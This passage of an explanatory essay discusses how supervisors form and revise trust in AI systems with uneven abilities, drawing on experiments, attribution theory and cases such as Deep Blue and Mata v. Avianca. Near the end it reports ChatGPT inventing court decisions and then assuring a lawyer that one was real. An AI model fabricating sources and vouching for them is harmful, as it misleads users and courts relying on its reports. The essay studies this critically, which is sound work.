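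For example, suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be able or weak. Able people pass an easy test 98% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak people pass them 90% and 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives these results:

| What the colleague does | Probability that the colleague is able |
|---|---|
| Passes the hard test | 75% |
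| Passes the easy test | 52% |
| Fails the hard test | 33% |
| Fails the easy test | 17% |

Because nearly everyone passes an easy test, passing it is almost no evidence of ability, but failing it is strong evidence of low ability. This reasoning is sound when applied to people, and designers of school tests use models that work this way to estimate pupils' proficiency.

The trouble begins when someone applies it to a machine with the wrong difficulties. If a task has difficulty $\delta^H$ for people and $\delta^A$ for an AI, the supervisor in the theory perceives the AI's difficulty as

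$$\tilde\delta^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A supervisor with $\lambda = 1$ will treat a failed spelling test as a disaster and a passed business-school exam as a triumph. But if an AI fails a fifth of all tasks regardless of how hard people find them, a failure at spelling is no worse a sign than a failure at anything else.

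### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, and gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of human difficulty, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

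Another 911 people estimated the probability that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and earned money for accuracy. A separate group of 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but the estimates were badly off for most individual questions. People expected ChatGPT to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest.

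Participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, half as fast as their estimates for people. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for people fell at almost the same rate as the ChatGPT estimates, so participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a very good human test-taker. The slower decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only partly.

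Dreyfuss and Raux compare these estimates with a flat line, since ChatGPT's accuracy did not depend on how difficult a problem was for humans. The estimates were wrong but not necessarily foolish, because the participants had no data on ChatGPT's mathematics and had to start from some assumption. How they learned from an example is more telling.

In the second part, each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of passing one of the hardest questions, saw whether it had passed or failed a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers included a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer because some of its mistakes were hard to believe. As the ability model predicts, a success raised estimates more if the question was hard, and a failure lowered them more if the question was easy. Calculated from the reported slopes, the difference between a typical hard question and an easy one was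 about 13 points after a success but only about 5 points after a failure.

Part of that difference may come from how similar the questions were. People had to predict performance on one of the hardest questions, so a success on another hard question was direct evidence about hard questions as well as a sign of ability. A failure on an easy question was a stronger sign of low ability, but the easy question was less similar to the one they had to predict. The experiment therefore shows that surprising successes and surprising failures both matter, but it can't establish that an impressive success generally counts for more than an embarrassing failure.

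### From one success to using the system for everything

Projection can keep a manager from giving an AI the right tasks. Suppose people get 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard tasks right, while an AI gets 66% of both. The best policy is to give the AI only the hard tasks, but Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects completely can never settle on such a policy.

The manager first gives the AI the hard tasks, and it gets 66% of them right. A person who did that well would be far more able than average and, on a standard curve from test theory, would get about 96% of the easy tasks right, so the manager hands those over too. The AI gets only 66% of them right. A manager who is certain that one level of ability governs both kinds of task then looks for the single level that best fits all the results. On the same curve, that level implies success rates of about 90% on the easy tasks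 and 42% on the hard ones. Both estimates are wrong, but both are above the human rates, so the manager keeps giving the AI both kinds of task.

Underestimating the AI is even harder to correct than overestimating it, because a manager who expects little of it and gives it nothing to do sees no evidence that could change this opinion.

Real people do not hold a theory so rigidly, and a second experiment tested how many would learn the better policy from experience. Participants made 60 decisions, 30 on easy mathematics tasks and 30 on hard ones, with the success rates given above. Each time, they chose a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided which to use for ten more tasks of each type. Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others worked with the same AI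 presented as a "black box", with no human features.

With Morgan, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). By the end, black-box participants' beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard tasks were no longer correlated, as one would expect if they were judging each task separately.

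These percentages come from a second sample of only 117 people. The 309 people in an earlier sample were also less likely to adopt the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which tasks people found hard. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the tasks "grade school" and "high school" level, and participants did choose the best policy more often with the black box. The evidence that a plainer presentation reduces blanket adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to better decisions.

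Using the AI for everything also lost few successes here. On the final twenty tasks, the best policy would produce 14.4 successes on average, the AI alone 13.2, and people alone 10.1. Participants had little to gain from telling the two kinds of task apart, but most did so even with Morgan. A supervisor whose AI was much worse than people at the easy tasks would presumably notice sooner, at least if they saw the results as promptly as the participants did.

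### An unreasonable answer about car seats

Projection can also lead people to stop using a good system. Dewey is a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back is useless. Advice on baby food is just as useless, but only the first is a mistake a person might make.

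Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real errors like these. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed the reasonable errors to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable errors to 454 others. The unreasonable errors reduced people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who saw reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones.

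Few people in either group went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 people and 6), so the choice of link is the more dependable result. It is also debatable whether the parents were wrong. They hadn't seen Dewey's good answers, and a reply about baby food does suggest that something has gone badly wrong. Their mistake, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, was to read the reply as if it came from a person, who would have to be very confused to give it. Dewey could misread one question bizarrely and still answer most others well.

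### One assistant at 30%, 60% and 90%

In these experiments, people judged an AI within one field. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether impressions spread between fields. In the study, 240 American adults worked with one assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In every round they chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

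People who ended one task with a higher opinion of the assistant also began the next with a higher one. A belief 10 points higher at the end of a task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next, depending on the statistical model.

Carrying some trust over to an unrelated task can be rational, although Biswas and colleagues treat it as a mistake because they assume that a rational user would reset completely. A full reset makes sense only if success at one task gives no information about the other, and a person meeting an assistant for the first time doesn't know whether it is a good one. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields suggests that an assistant that beats its rivals at grammar will often beat them at travel planning too. If that figure applied here, and assistants differed about equally on both tasks, a user could reasonably carry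 over as much as two-thirds of a surprise. The true correlation among assistants of the same age may well be lower, but carrying over 3 to 4 points in 10 does not look excessive.

The grammar task gave participants another good reason to carry their judgment of the assistant over to a different task. They had to say whether a sentence was correct, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. An assistant that is right only 30% of the time does worse than guessing, and a sensible user might suspect that it is broken.

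The correlation may also overstate how much impressions carry over from one task to another. Some people are optimistic about AI in general and give high estimates for every task, regardless of what they have just seen. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at changes within each person, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points in 10 and was no longer statistically significant. This check probably understates the effect, because each person moved between tasks only twice and the belief at the end of the second task partly reflects the belief at its start. Still, a large part of the 3 to 4 points could come from differences between people rather than changes in their beliefs.

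The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence, since chance decided which task came first. For each extra point of accuracy, people's starting belief about the next task was 0.088 points higher, so those who came from the 90% task started about 5 points higher than those who came from the 30% task. Each task always had the same accuracy, so something else about the grammar or picture tasks could have caused this difference. Still, people's impressions of the assistant do seem to have carried over modestly from one task to the next.

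The effect on reliance was probably small too. Participants whose belief was 10 points higher had about 20% higher odds of letting the assistant answer, so a 5-point difference in starting belief would raise the odds by about 10%.

### Half as much learning as expected

Within each task, participants learned from the results, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian learner, who treats a starting belief as if it came from $n_0$ earlier answers. If the learner's current belief is $m_{t-1}$, then the $t$-th answer should change it by

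$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0+t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who begins at 70%, with a starting belief worth nine answers, should drop by 0.7/10, or 7 points, after an initial error. Participants typically moved about half as far as the formula required.

The value of $n_0$ came from the participants' own forecasts. Before each task, they said what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. So people changed their minds by about half as much as they had forecast. Many of the forecasts were inconsistent, and such noise can make learning look slower than it is. The strictest check left only 3,430 usable revisions out of 7,200 rounds. But the rate was also close to a half under looser checks, so people were probably somewhat slow to update.

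Slow learning matters more for a supervisor than trust carried over from another task. Someone who starts with too high an opinion of a system, for whatever reason, needs to see about twice as many errors before that opinion becomes accurate.

### Displaying more abilities does not raise trust by itself

If success at one task raises trust in an assistant's work on other tasks, an assistant might gain trust just by appearing versatile. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. An AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines showed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check.

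People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile than people who saw fewer. They did not reliably rate it as more intelligent, and they trusted its ability, integrity and goodwill no more. People who considered it versatile also tended to consider it intelligent, with a standardised association of 0.60. But displaying more functions had an effect of only 0.13 on perceived intelligence, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. As with the halo effect, the strong correlation between the two ratings was poor evidence that one had caused the other.

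The participants saw a single screen and never learned whether the fact-check was any good, which may be why the display had so little effect. They could see from the three functions what the assistant attempts, but they would have needed to see a solved problem to know what it can do.

### Punishing a machine for its errors

The danger discussed so far comes mainly from an impressive success. Much research describes the reverse, in which people abandon a machine after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that even minor mistakes could put people off simple algorithms, and that people punished the algorithm more harshly than they would a human adviser.

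Errors on easy tasks seem to damage trust especially. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. Those whose aid missed easy targets disagreed with it more often on difficult ones, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall. Anthis and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people considered a predictive model less accurate if its errors were on items labelled "easy".

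One system's failure can also reduce trust in other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people who learned of a failure by one government algorithm expected failures from another, and that they generalised more between algorithms than between officials. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. Biswas and colleagues describe two similar findings. Richardson and colleagues found that one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who had seen one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AIs, more strongly than they did with human agents.

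Algorithm aversion and excessive trust can both follow from the ability model. If a supervisor assumes that one level of ability explains everything a system does, success at a hard task raises their expectations for all tasks, and failure at an easy one lowers them. A supervisor of a jagged system should expect to see both results. The model is less useful for explaining why a supervisor might keep a high opinion of a system after it fails at an easy task. Whether they do depends on the cause they give for the failure.

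### Easy errors that did not lower the bids

The harm to trust from errors on easy tasks is less certain than the older studies suggest. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, either always on the simplest diagrams or always on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly chosen price, they got to use the tool and paid that price instead of their bid, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

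More errors led to lower bids, with an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams hardly mattered. People bid 23 cents after errors on simple ones and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a difference of a cent or two, but probably not the 5 cents that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

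Bids also fell by only 6 cents when the tool made five errors in ten tries rather than one. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25, so bids should have fallen by 20 cents if the success rates had carried over to the new diagrams. The rates might not have carried over, because participants had to write their own prompts, and participants may also have been cautious about gambling. Even so, the pattern resembles the slow learning in the three-task experiment.

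Easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be, by slightly more than hard errors did, so trust and reliance do not always change together. An exploratory analysis also found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who read or watched more about AI did not, perhaps because they already knew that it can fail at simple things.

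Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how closely a system's pattern of errors matches the user's expectations and how clearly the user can see that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but we rely on it without hesitation because we know exactly what it can do. In their experiment, a pattern of failing only on the simplest diagrams would have been odd, but participants could have learned it easily, especially since the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity.

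The null result may also have arisen because the test compared average bids across new diagrams that ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. That person would have learned the tool's capability profile, as a good supervisor should.

### Feedback, obviousness and record

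Whether an error lowers people's trust in an AI seems to depend on three conditions, although none of these experiments varied all three together. The most basic is feedback, because people must recognise an error before it can lower their trust. Participants in the mathematics, three-task and diagram experiments learned immediately whether the AI was right, but few supervisors get such immediate feedback.

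Quick feedback can help skilled users judge when to trust an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed a trivia competition in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions the agents could answer on their own unless their team "muted" them, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on subjects where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and that together those eight won 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained them.

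This is much closer to component-specific trust than to system-wide trust. The teams could even judge two abilities of one agent separately, because they still saw a muted agent's suggestions on questions that the team answered together. But their timing was poor, even though they were expert players who saw the results of every question. They muted an agent too late in 73% of cases. In 18% they muted it too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a round of twenty.

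How obvious an error is also affects trust. During one game, a question began by describing a large-headed man with a multicoloured top hat in a work of art. An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game. An absurd answer like this is easy to recognise as wrong, and it also suggests low ability to anyone who judges the machine by human standards. In the mathematics experiment, participants learned of every failure and still reacted more to failures on easy problems. Ease of recognition therefore can't fully explain the reaction, though it may explain most of it outside the laboratory.

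The longer a system's record, the less a single error should change a supervisor's estimate of its accuracy. Under the Bayesian formula, a supervisor who expects 90% accuracy based on nine earlier answers should lower that estimate by 9 points after one error. If the same expectation is based on 99 answers, the error should lower it by less than 1 point. A supervisor with a long record to go on can therefore reasonably give one failure little weight, but only if the record comes from the same task or from one whose results are actually correlated with it. If Claude gets a registration deadline wrong, the supervisor has less reason to discount the error after a hundred correct proofs than after a hundred correct deadlines.

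## What supervisors decide an error means

How much an error lowers a supervisor's expectations depends on what the supervisor thinks caused it. In attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events, the American psychologist Bernard Weiner holds that people look for a cause mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected. Supervisors are therefore likely to look for one when an AI model with a brilliant reputation makes a simple mistake.

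### How people work out a cause

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the covariation principle, which holds that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when it occurs and absent when it doesn't. An editor who applied it to the wrong registration deadline in the voter guide would ask whether Claude gets this question wrong every time (consistency), whether it fails only at this kind of question (distinctiveness), and whether others get it wrong too (consensus). If Claude fails every time, also fails at many other things, and nobody else has trouble, the fault is probably Claude's. The circumstances are probably to blame if Claude usually gets the question right, does well elsewhere, and others struggle too.

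The principle can mislead someone who supervises a jagged system. When a nurse who does everything else well makes a mistake, a supervisor naturally looks for a cause outside the nurse, since people's abilities tend to go together. A jagged system's success at other tasks is weaker evidence that it can do this one, so the editor learns more by checking whether it keeps failing here. Kelley's scheme allows for a missing ability, because repeated failure at one task that others can do suggests a mismatch between the performer and the task. But the editor needs several answers to see the pattern, and Kelley accepted that people often settle on a cause after a single event.

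Consensus is easier to check. In the voting test, ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude, so the questions can't have been impossible for a chatbot.

According to Kelley's discounting principle, people give a possible cause less weight when other plausible causes are present. When an AI model makes an error, there are nearly always other plausible explanations besides a lack of ability. The user may have worded the request badly, a web page may have been out of date, or a search may have failed. Each possibility makes "the model can't do this" a little less convincing, even if nobody has checked whether it applies.

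### Causes that last and causes that pass

Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, sorted causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it at will). People can usually change their effort, for example, but not their aptitude. Weiner linked controllability mainly to emotions such as anger and pity, and stability to expectations. People who think the cause of a failure will last expect more failures, while people who think it has passed may not change their expectations at all.

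Locus and stability are easy to confuse, because the excuses that come to mind first are both external and temporary. The wrong deadline could have a cause of any of the four kinds:

| | Likely to recur | Unlikely to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | It confuses the rules of different states | It produced a bad answer by chance |
| Outside the model | The editor never says which election is meant | A web page failed to load |

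An editor who blames their own wording has cleared the model, but has no reason to expect better dates tomorrow unless the wording changes.

A 1976 experiment, which Weiner described in an earlier article, tested separately whether people's expectations depend on a cause being lasting and whether they depend on it being internal. Participants succeeded at between zero and five block-design puzzles in a row, then estimated how many of the next ten they would solve. Those who credited a lasting cause (they were always good at such puzzles, or the puzzles were always easy) expected to solve more than those who credited luck or special effort. Whether the cause was internal or external made no difference. However, the experiment covered only successes, and a later study that tried to correct its methods found some support for the rival view that it matters whether the cause is internal or external.

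The wider evidence is fairly consistent. Weiner's 1985 article lists twelve studies in which people who attributed an outcome to a lasting cause were more certain it would happen again. In six of them, the researchers supplied the cause, which helps to show that beliefs about causes change expectations and not just the reverse. But most of those six used invented stories, and Weiner conceded that none of the studies was definitive. This pattern also holds outside the laboratory. Customers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company expected more faults and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment were content with an exchange. Parole decisions depended partly on whether the cause of the crime seemed likely to last, and offenders saw the causes of their own crimes as more temporary than prison officials did.

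Other researchers suggested a fourth property, globality, which is how many situations a cause affects. A pupil who fails a mathematics exam can blame poor mathematical aptitude or low intelligence, but only low intelligence would give the pupil reason to expect trouble in history too. Weiner hesitated to add globality because no study of how people sort causes had found it. For supervisors of a system with uneven capabilities, globality matters at least as much as stability. "Claude is weak on election dates" and "Claude is unreliable" both name lasting internal causes, but the second leads to much more checking.

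### Why a more surprising failure can matter less

A supervisor's high opinion of a system can persist after an error because it affects how the supervisor explains the error. A supervisor who expects success is surprised by a failure and therefore looks for an unusual cause, such as bad luck or a faulty tool. Because that cause seems temporary, the supervisor's expectation of success hardly falls.

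*Causal attributions for success and failure in relation to expectations of success* (Feather and Simon, 1971) tested whether people explain unexpected results differently from expected ones. Participants took a ten-item anagram test and needed five right answers to pass. The researchers first gave some of them easy or hard practice anagrams, to raise or lower their confidence, and grouped the rest by how confident they already were. They set the test's difficulty so that half would pass and half would fail. Participants who failed blamed bad luck more, and lack of ability less, if they had expected to pass. Those who passed likewise credited luck more, and ability less, if they had expected to fail.

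A tendency to protect an existing opinion, good or bad, could explain why confident participants blamed luck for their failures and unconfident ones put their successes down to luck. Participants were judging themselves, so vanity might also explain the first result, but it can't easily explain the second.

Valle and Frieze (1976) put the steps into a formula. In their model, a prediction $P$ depends on the initial expectation $E$ and on the outcome $O$, with the outcome counting for more when people attribute it to stable causes $S$:

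$$P = f\{E + O[f(S)]\}$$

The formula leaves both functions open, but a simple version shows how it works. Let $s$ be the share of the outcome that the supervisor puts down to lasting causes, and let the expectation move that fraction of the way towards what happened:

$$P = E + s(O-E)$$

Suppose a supervisor expects success with 90% probability and the system fails, so $O = 0$. If $s$ is always one half, their expectation drops to 45%. If surprise instead reduces $s$, so that $s = 1 - |O-E|$, they attribute only a tenth of the failure to lasting causes, and their expectation drops to 81%. Under this second rule, a supervisor who expected 70% drops to 49%, and one who expected 50% drops to 25%. The most confident supervisor, who was the most surprised, changes their mind least. The exact numbers follow from an invented rule, but Valle and Frieze reached the same general conclusion that, beyond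 a certain point, a larger gap between expectation and outcome has less influence on later predictions.

This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that ChatGPT's failures on easy mathematics questions surprised people most and lowered their estimates of it most. The results may differ because their participants saw one multiple-choice question and a screenshot of the wrong answer, so they had no prompt, web page or missing tool to blame. A surprising error may lower a supervisor's estimate less when there is something else to blame. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied both surprise and the available excuses.

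In two experiments on how people judge others, Regan, Straus and Fazio (1974) found that observers tended to attribute behaviour to the actor when it fitted their feelings about that person, and to circumstances when it didn't. They were therefore more likely to attribute poor performance to circumstances if they liked the person. Stereotypes can have a similar effect. Dobbins and colleagues asked people to judge a subordinate who had missed a critical deadline, and participants gave more external causes and chose milder responses if the subordinate was a man. Neither study manipulated the person's record of success, which is what a supervisor of an AI model usually relies on.

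### Supervisors with a poor performer

Mitchell and Wood (1980) studied how a nurse's work record affects the way supervisors explain poor performance. They gave 23 nursing supervisors six written descriptions of poor performance, which varied in the information they gave about the nurse's earlier work, the nurse's other work, and how colleagues coped with the same task. The supervisors chose external causes when the nurse had done the task well before, did other tasks well, and had colleagues who also found it difficult. They blamed the nurse when the pattern was the opposite.

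Kelley's principle predicts this, and the habit was probably sensible for nurses. But supervisors who bring it to an AI model will count the model's successes on unrelated tasks in its favour when they judge a mistake. The study was small, and its supervisors were reading descriptions, with no patient, colleague or rota to worry about.

Later research broadly supports the influence of a good record but suggests that other factors can matter more. Auditors attributed a subordinate's poor work to different causes depending on the subordinate's work history and the client's history. In *Factors affecting supervisors' use of disciplinary actions following poor performance* (Trahan and Steiner, 1994), nursing supervisors answered questionnaires about discipline. Work history and perceived causes were both related to how severely they acted, but the seriousness of the incident contributed most.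 Mitchell and Wood also found that supervisors responded more punitively when the outcome was worse, even though the subordinate had no control over how bad it was.

Being close to the supervisor may also help. A study of sales managers, *The effect of vertical exchange relationships on the performance attributions*, found that managers might favour staff they were close to when explaining those employees' results, and that this affected how managers responded.

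However, supervisors do not excuse most failures. *Managerial Attribution and Response* asked managers in India to judge episodes of poor performance and found a general bias towards blaming the subordinate. A good record may therefore soften the blame without removing it. Fedor and colleagues' study of supervisors at work also gives reason to doubt the laboratory results. It found that the length and nature of the working relationship affected the causes supervisors gave, but its results for the subordinate's performance and for how well the two got on personally conflicted with earlier research, most of it from laboratories.

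A supervisor's own interests can also affect how they respond to poor performance. Ilgen, Mitchell and Frederickson (1981), in *Poor Performers*, put students in charge of 42 small groups doing clerical work and gave them faked results for each subordinate. When the supervisors' pay depended on the group, they tended to rate poor performers slightly more favourably. Yet they blamed bad luck and the difficulty of the task about as much as supervisors with no such stake, so their leniency doesn't seem to have come from explaining the failures differently. Looft, in *An attribution theory model of prescriptive actions by supervisors*, had 160 students play supervisors who watched poor performers on video. How valuable they expected the subordinate to be in future changed how their beliefs about the cause affected the action they chose. A team that has built its work around one AI model has both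 kinds of interest, because it has a stake in the results and expects to keep needing the model.

The supervisors in Ilgen and colleagues' experiment also rated high performers as more pleasant, although they had no evidence for this. If success makes people likeable, and people excuse those they like, a good record could lead supervisors to excuse a worker's errors both directly and by making them like the worker more. The findings on liking and excusing come from different experiments, and no single experiment has shown that success leads people to excuse errors through liking.

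Apologies also soften a supervisor's response, according to research reviewed by Ilgen and colleagues. Chatbots often apologise when a user corrects them. A nurse's apology is some evidence that the nurse has noticed the mistake and will take more care, but a chatbot's apology is much weaker evidence that its next answer will be better. Unless the correction is stored, the same model starts the next conversation with the same weakness.

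### Credit that a good record builds up

Edwin Hollander offered a different account in 1958. He proposed that members of a group build up "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good opinion, by being competent and meeting the group's expectations. They can then depart from those expectations, up to a point, without losing their standing. In an experiment he published in 1960, groups worked on a series of problems with a hidden accomplice who was usually right. The accomplice gained influence as the trials went on, and the group was more tolerant of the accomplice breaking its procedures if the accomplice had followed them at first.

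The theory concerns broken norms rather than wrong answers, so it applies to an AI model only by analogy. It would explain why a supervisor might let a strange choice pass without attributing it to any cause. It also treats credit as belonging to the group member rather than to a particular task, which is risky if a system earned credit in mathematics and a supervisor extends it to the system's answers about election dates.

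Credit and attribution lead to similar predictions about repeated errors. A member who keeps drawing on credit uses it up, and in Weiner's theory, people who fail repeatedly stop blaming their effort and begin to blame their ability or the task. The protection should therefore be strongest for the first few errors. Supervisors who see only a few of a system's errors, spread over months and different tasks, may never reach the point where the protection ends.

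### Five explanations, and a blunder taken for insight

Supervisors who want to keep a high opinion of a system can say that an apparent error was actually an insight, that the request was badly worded, that the data or tools were at fault, that the error was a one-off, or that it was real but trivial. Any of these explanations may be true, and each can be tested against observation. But a supervisor who moves on to the next explanation whenever a test rules one out will never have to change their opinion of the system.

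The first explanation is hardest to judge when the system is better than the supervisor. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and some expert commentators first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The move proved to be very strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the opposite case. On 3 May 1997, it lost the first game of its rematch with the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On its 44th move, in a losing position, it moved a rook for no obvious purpose, and it resigned one move later. According to Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Kasparov's side worked out that the more natural rook move would also have lost, but only after a long sequence, and Kasparov concluded that the computer had seen further ahead than he had thought possible. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers,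 told Silver that the move was the result of a bug in which the program failed to choose a move and fell back on picking one at random.

Kasparov lost the second game and then the match. Silver suggests that the misreading contributed, but Kasparov denies that the strange move caused his poor play in the second game. Campbell was in a good position to know about the bug, but it is harder to establish what Kasparov concluded from the move.

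Deep Blue's logs would have settled whether the move was insight, because they would show a line of analysis if the move came from a deep plan rather than a random choice. Kasparov asked for the logs during the match, but IBM published them only later. Without logs, a supervisor can give the system the same position again, or have a strong independent program check whether the move had the supposed benefit. Later moves can also help, as they did with AlphaGo, but Deep Blue resigned too soon for that.

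### Blaming the request

Suppose the editor asks for "the registration deadline" in a state with one deadline for registering by mail and a later one for registering in person. Claude gives the later date, but the guide needs the earlier one. The request was ambiguous, so the editor is partly to blame, but a good researcher would have asked which date the editor meant or given both.

Human-computer interaction researchers describe a problem of envisioning, in which users of generative AI have to work out what to ask for while unsure what the tool can do and how it will interpret the request. Anthis and colleagues note that users often can't tell whether they or the tool are more at fault for an error. In their diagram experiment, one question about difficulty let participants answer that the tool could do the task but they couldn't find the right prompt, or that the tool couldn't do it with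 any prompt. The first answer protects the tool's reputation and is almost impossible to refute by trying more prompts, because an untried one might work.

For a fairer check, the editor could decide in advance what a clear request would contain, such as the state, the election and the method of registration, and then make that request in several new conversations. If the date is still wrong, the wording was not the main cause. The editor could also show the original request to a colleague. If the colleague understands it at once, it was clear enough for a person, although the model may need more detail.

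It is unclear whether people usually blame the tool or themselves for an error. Research on self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances, suggests that users will blame the tool, but this may depend on how they feel about it. In a 2003 study, Youngme Moon found that people were more willing to accept responsibility for a bad outcome if they had first exchanged personal information with the computer.

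Recent experiments on work shared between a person and an AI show how firmly people can blame the person for errors. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some conditions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant helped to catch the mistake. The final schedule was always correct. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but the assistant gained no trust by correcting them. In a second experiment, 166 people imagined being patients while they watched a technician scan for a blood clot. The technician's errors again lowered opinions of the technician, while trust in the AI was comparatively unaffected.

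In both experiments the person made the error and the AI was right, so the results don't show whom people blame when the AI is wrong. Participants also watched someone else work with the AI instead of writing prompts themselves. Still, the results suggest that people can revise their opinion of the person working with an AI while their opinion of the AI stays much the same. A user who accepts the blame for a bad prompt would be doing something similar, but that needs a separate test.

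An error may come from how the user and the model work together, rather than from either one alone. Eberly, Holley and colleagues argue in *Beyond Internal and External* that people at work also attribute outcomes to the relationship between two parties. For example, an editor who writes short requests may get good results from a model that asks questions and bad ones from a model that guesses. Neither the editor nor the guessing model is solely at fault, but the errors will continue until one of them changes, so a poor fit can last as long as a missing ability.

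### Blaming the data or the tools

Anthropic's suggestion that some of Claude's safeguards were inactive in the voting test is an explanation of this kind. The best check is to fix the suspected part and repeat the task, as the nonprofit did when it compared the developer interface with the web version. If the editor gives Claude the correct official page and still gets the wrong date, an old web page can't be the whole explanation. Even a true explanation may not help users, because if a model's search tool regularly returns old pages, people who rely on the two together will regularly get wrong dates.

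Supervisors can also blame their own tools. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan wrote in a June 2023 opinion that the brief cited court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them. Schwartz had looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it either.

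He told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT had found the case somewhere, and that the case might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to access. It had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up, because he thought ChatGPT was a kind of powerful search engine. His reasoning would have been fair for a search engine, which finds documents that other databases miss but doesn't write new ones.

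One of Schwartz's explanations, that *Varghese* was unpublished, was easy to test. The citation gave a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, which prints published decisions, and anyone who looked up that page would have found part of a different case. He instead asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text from ChatGPT.

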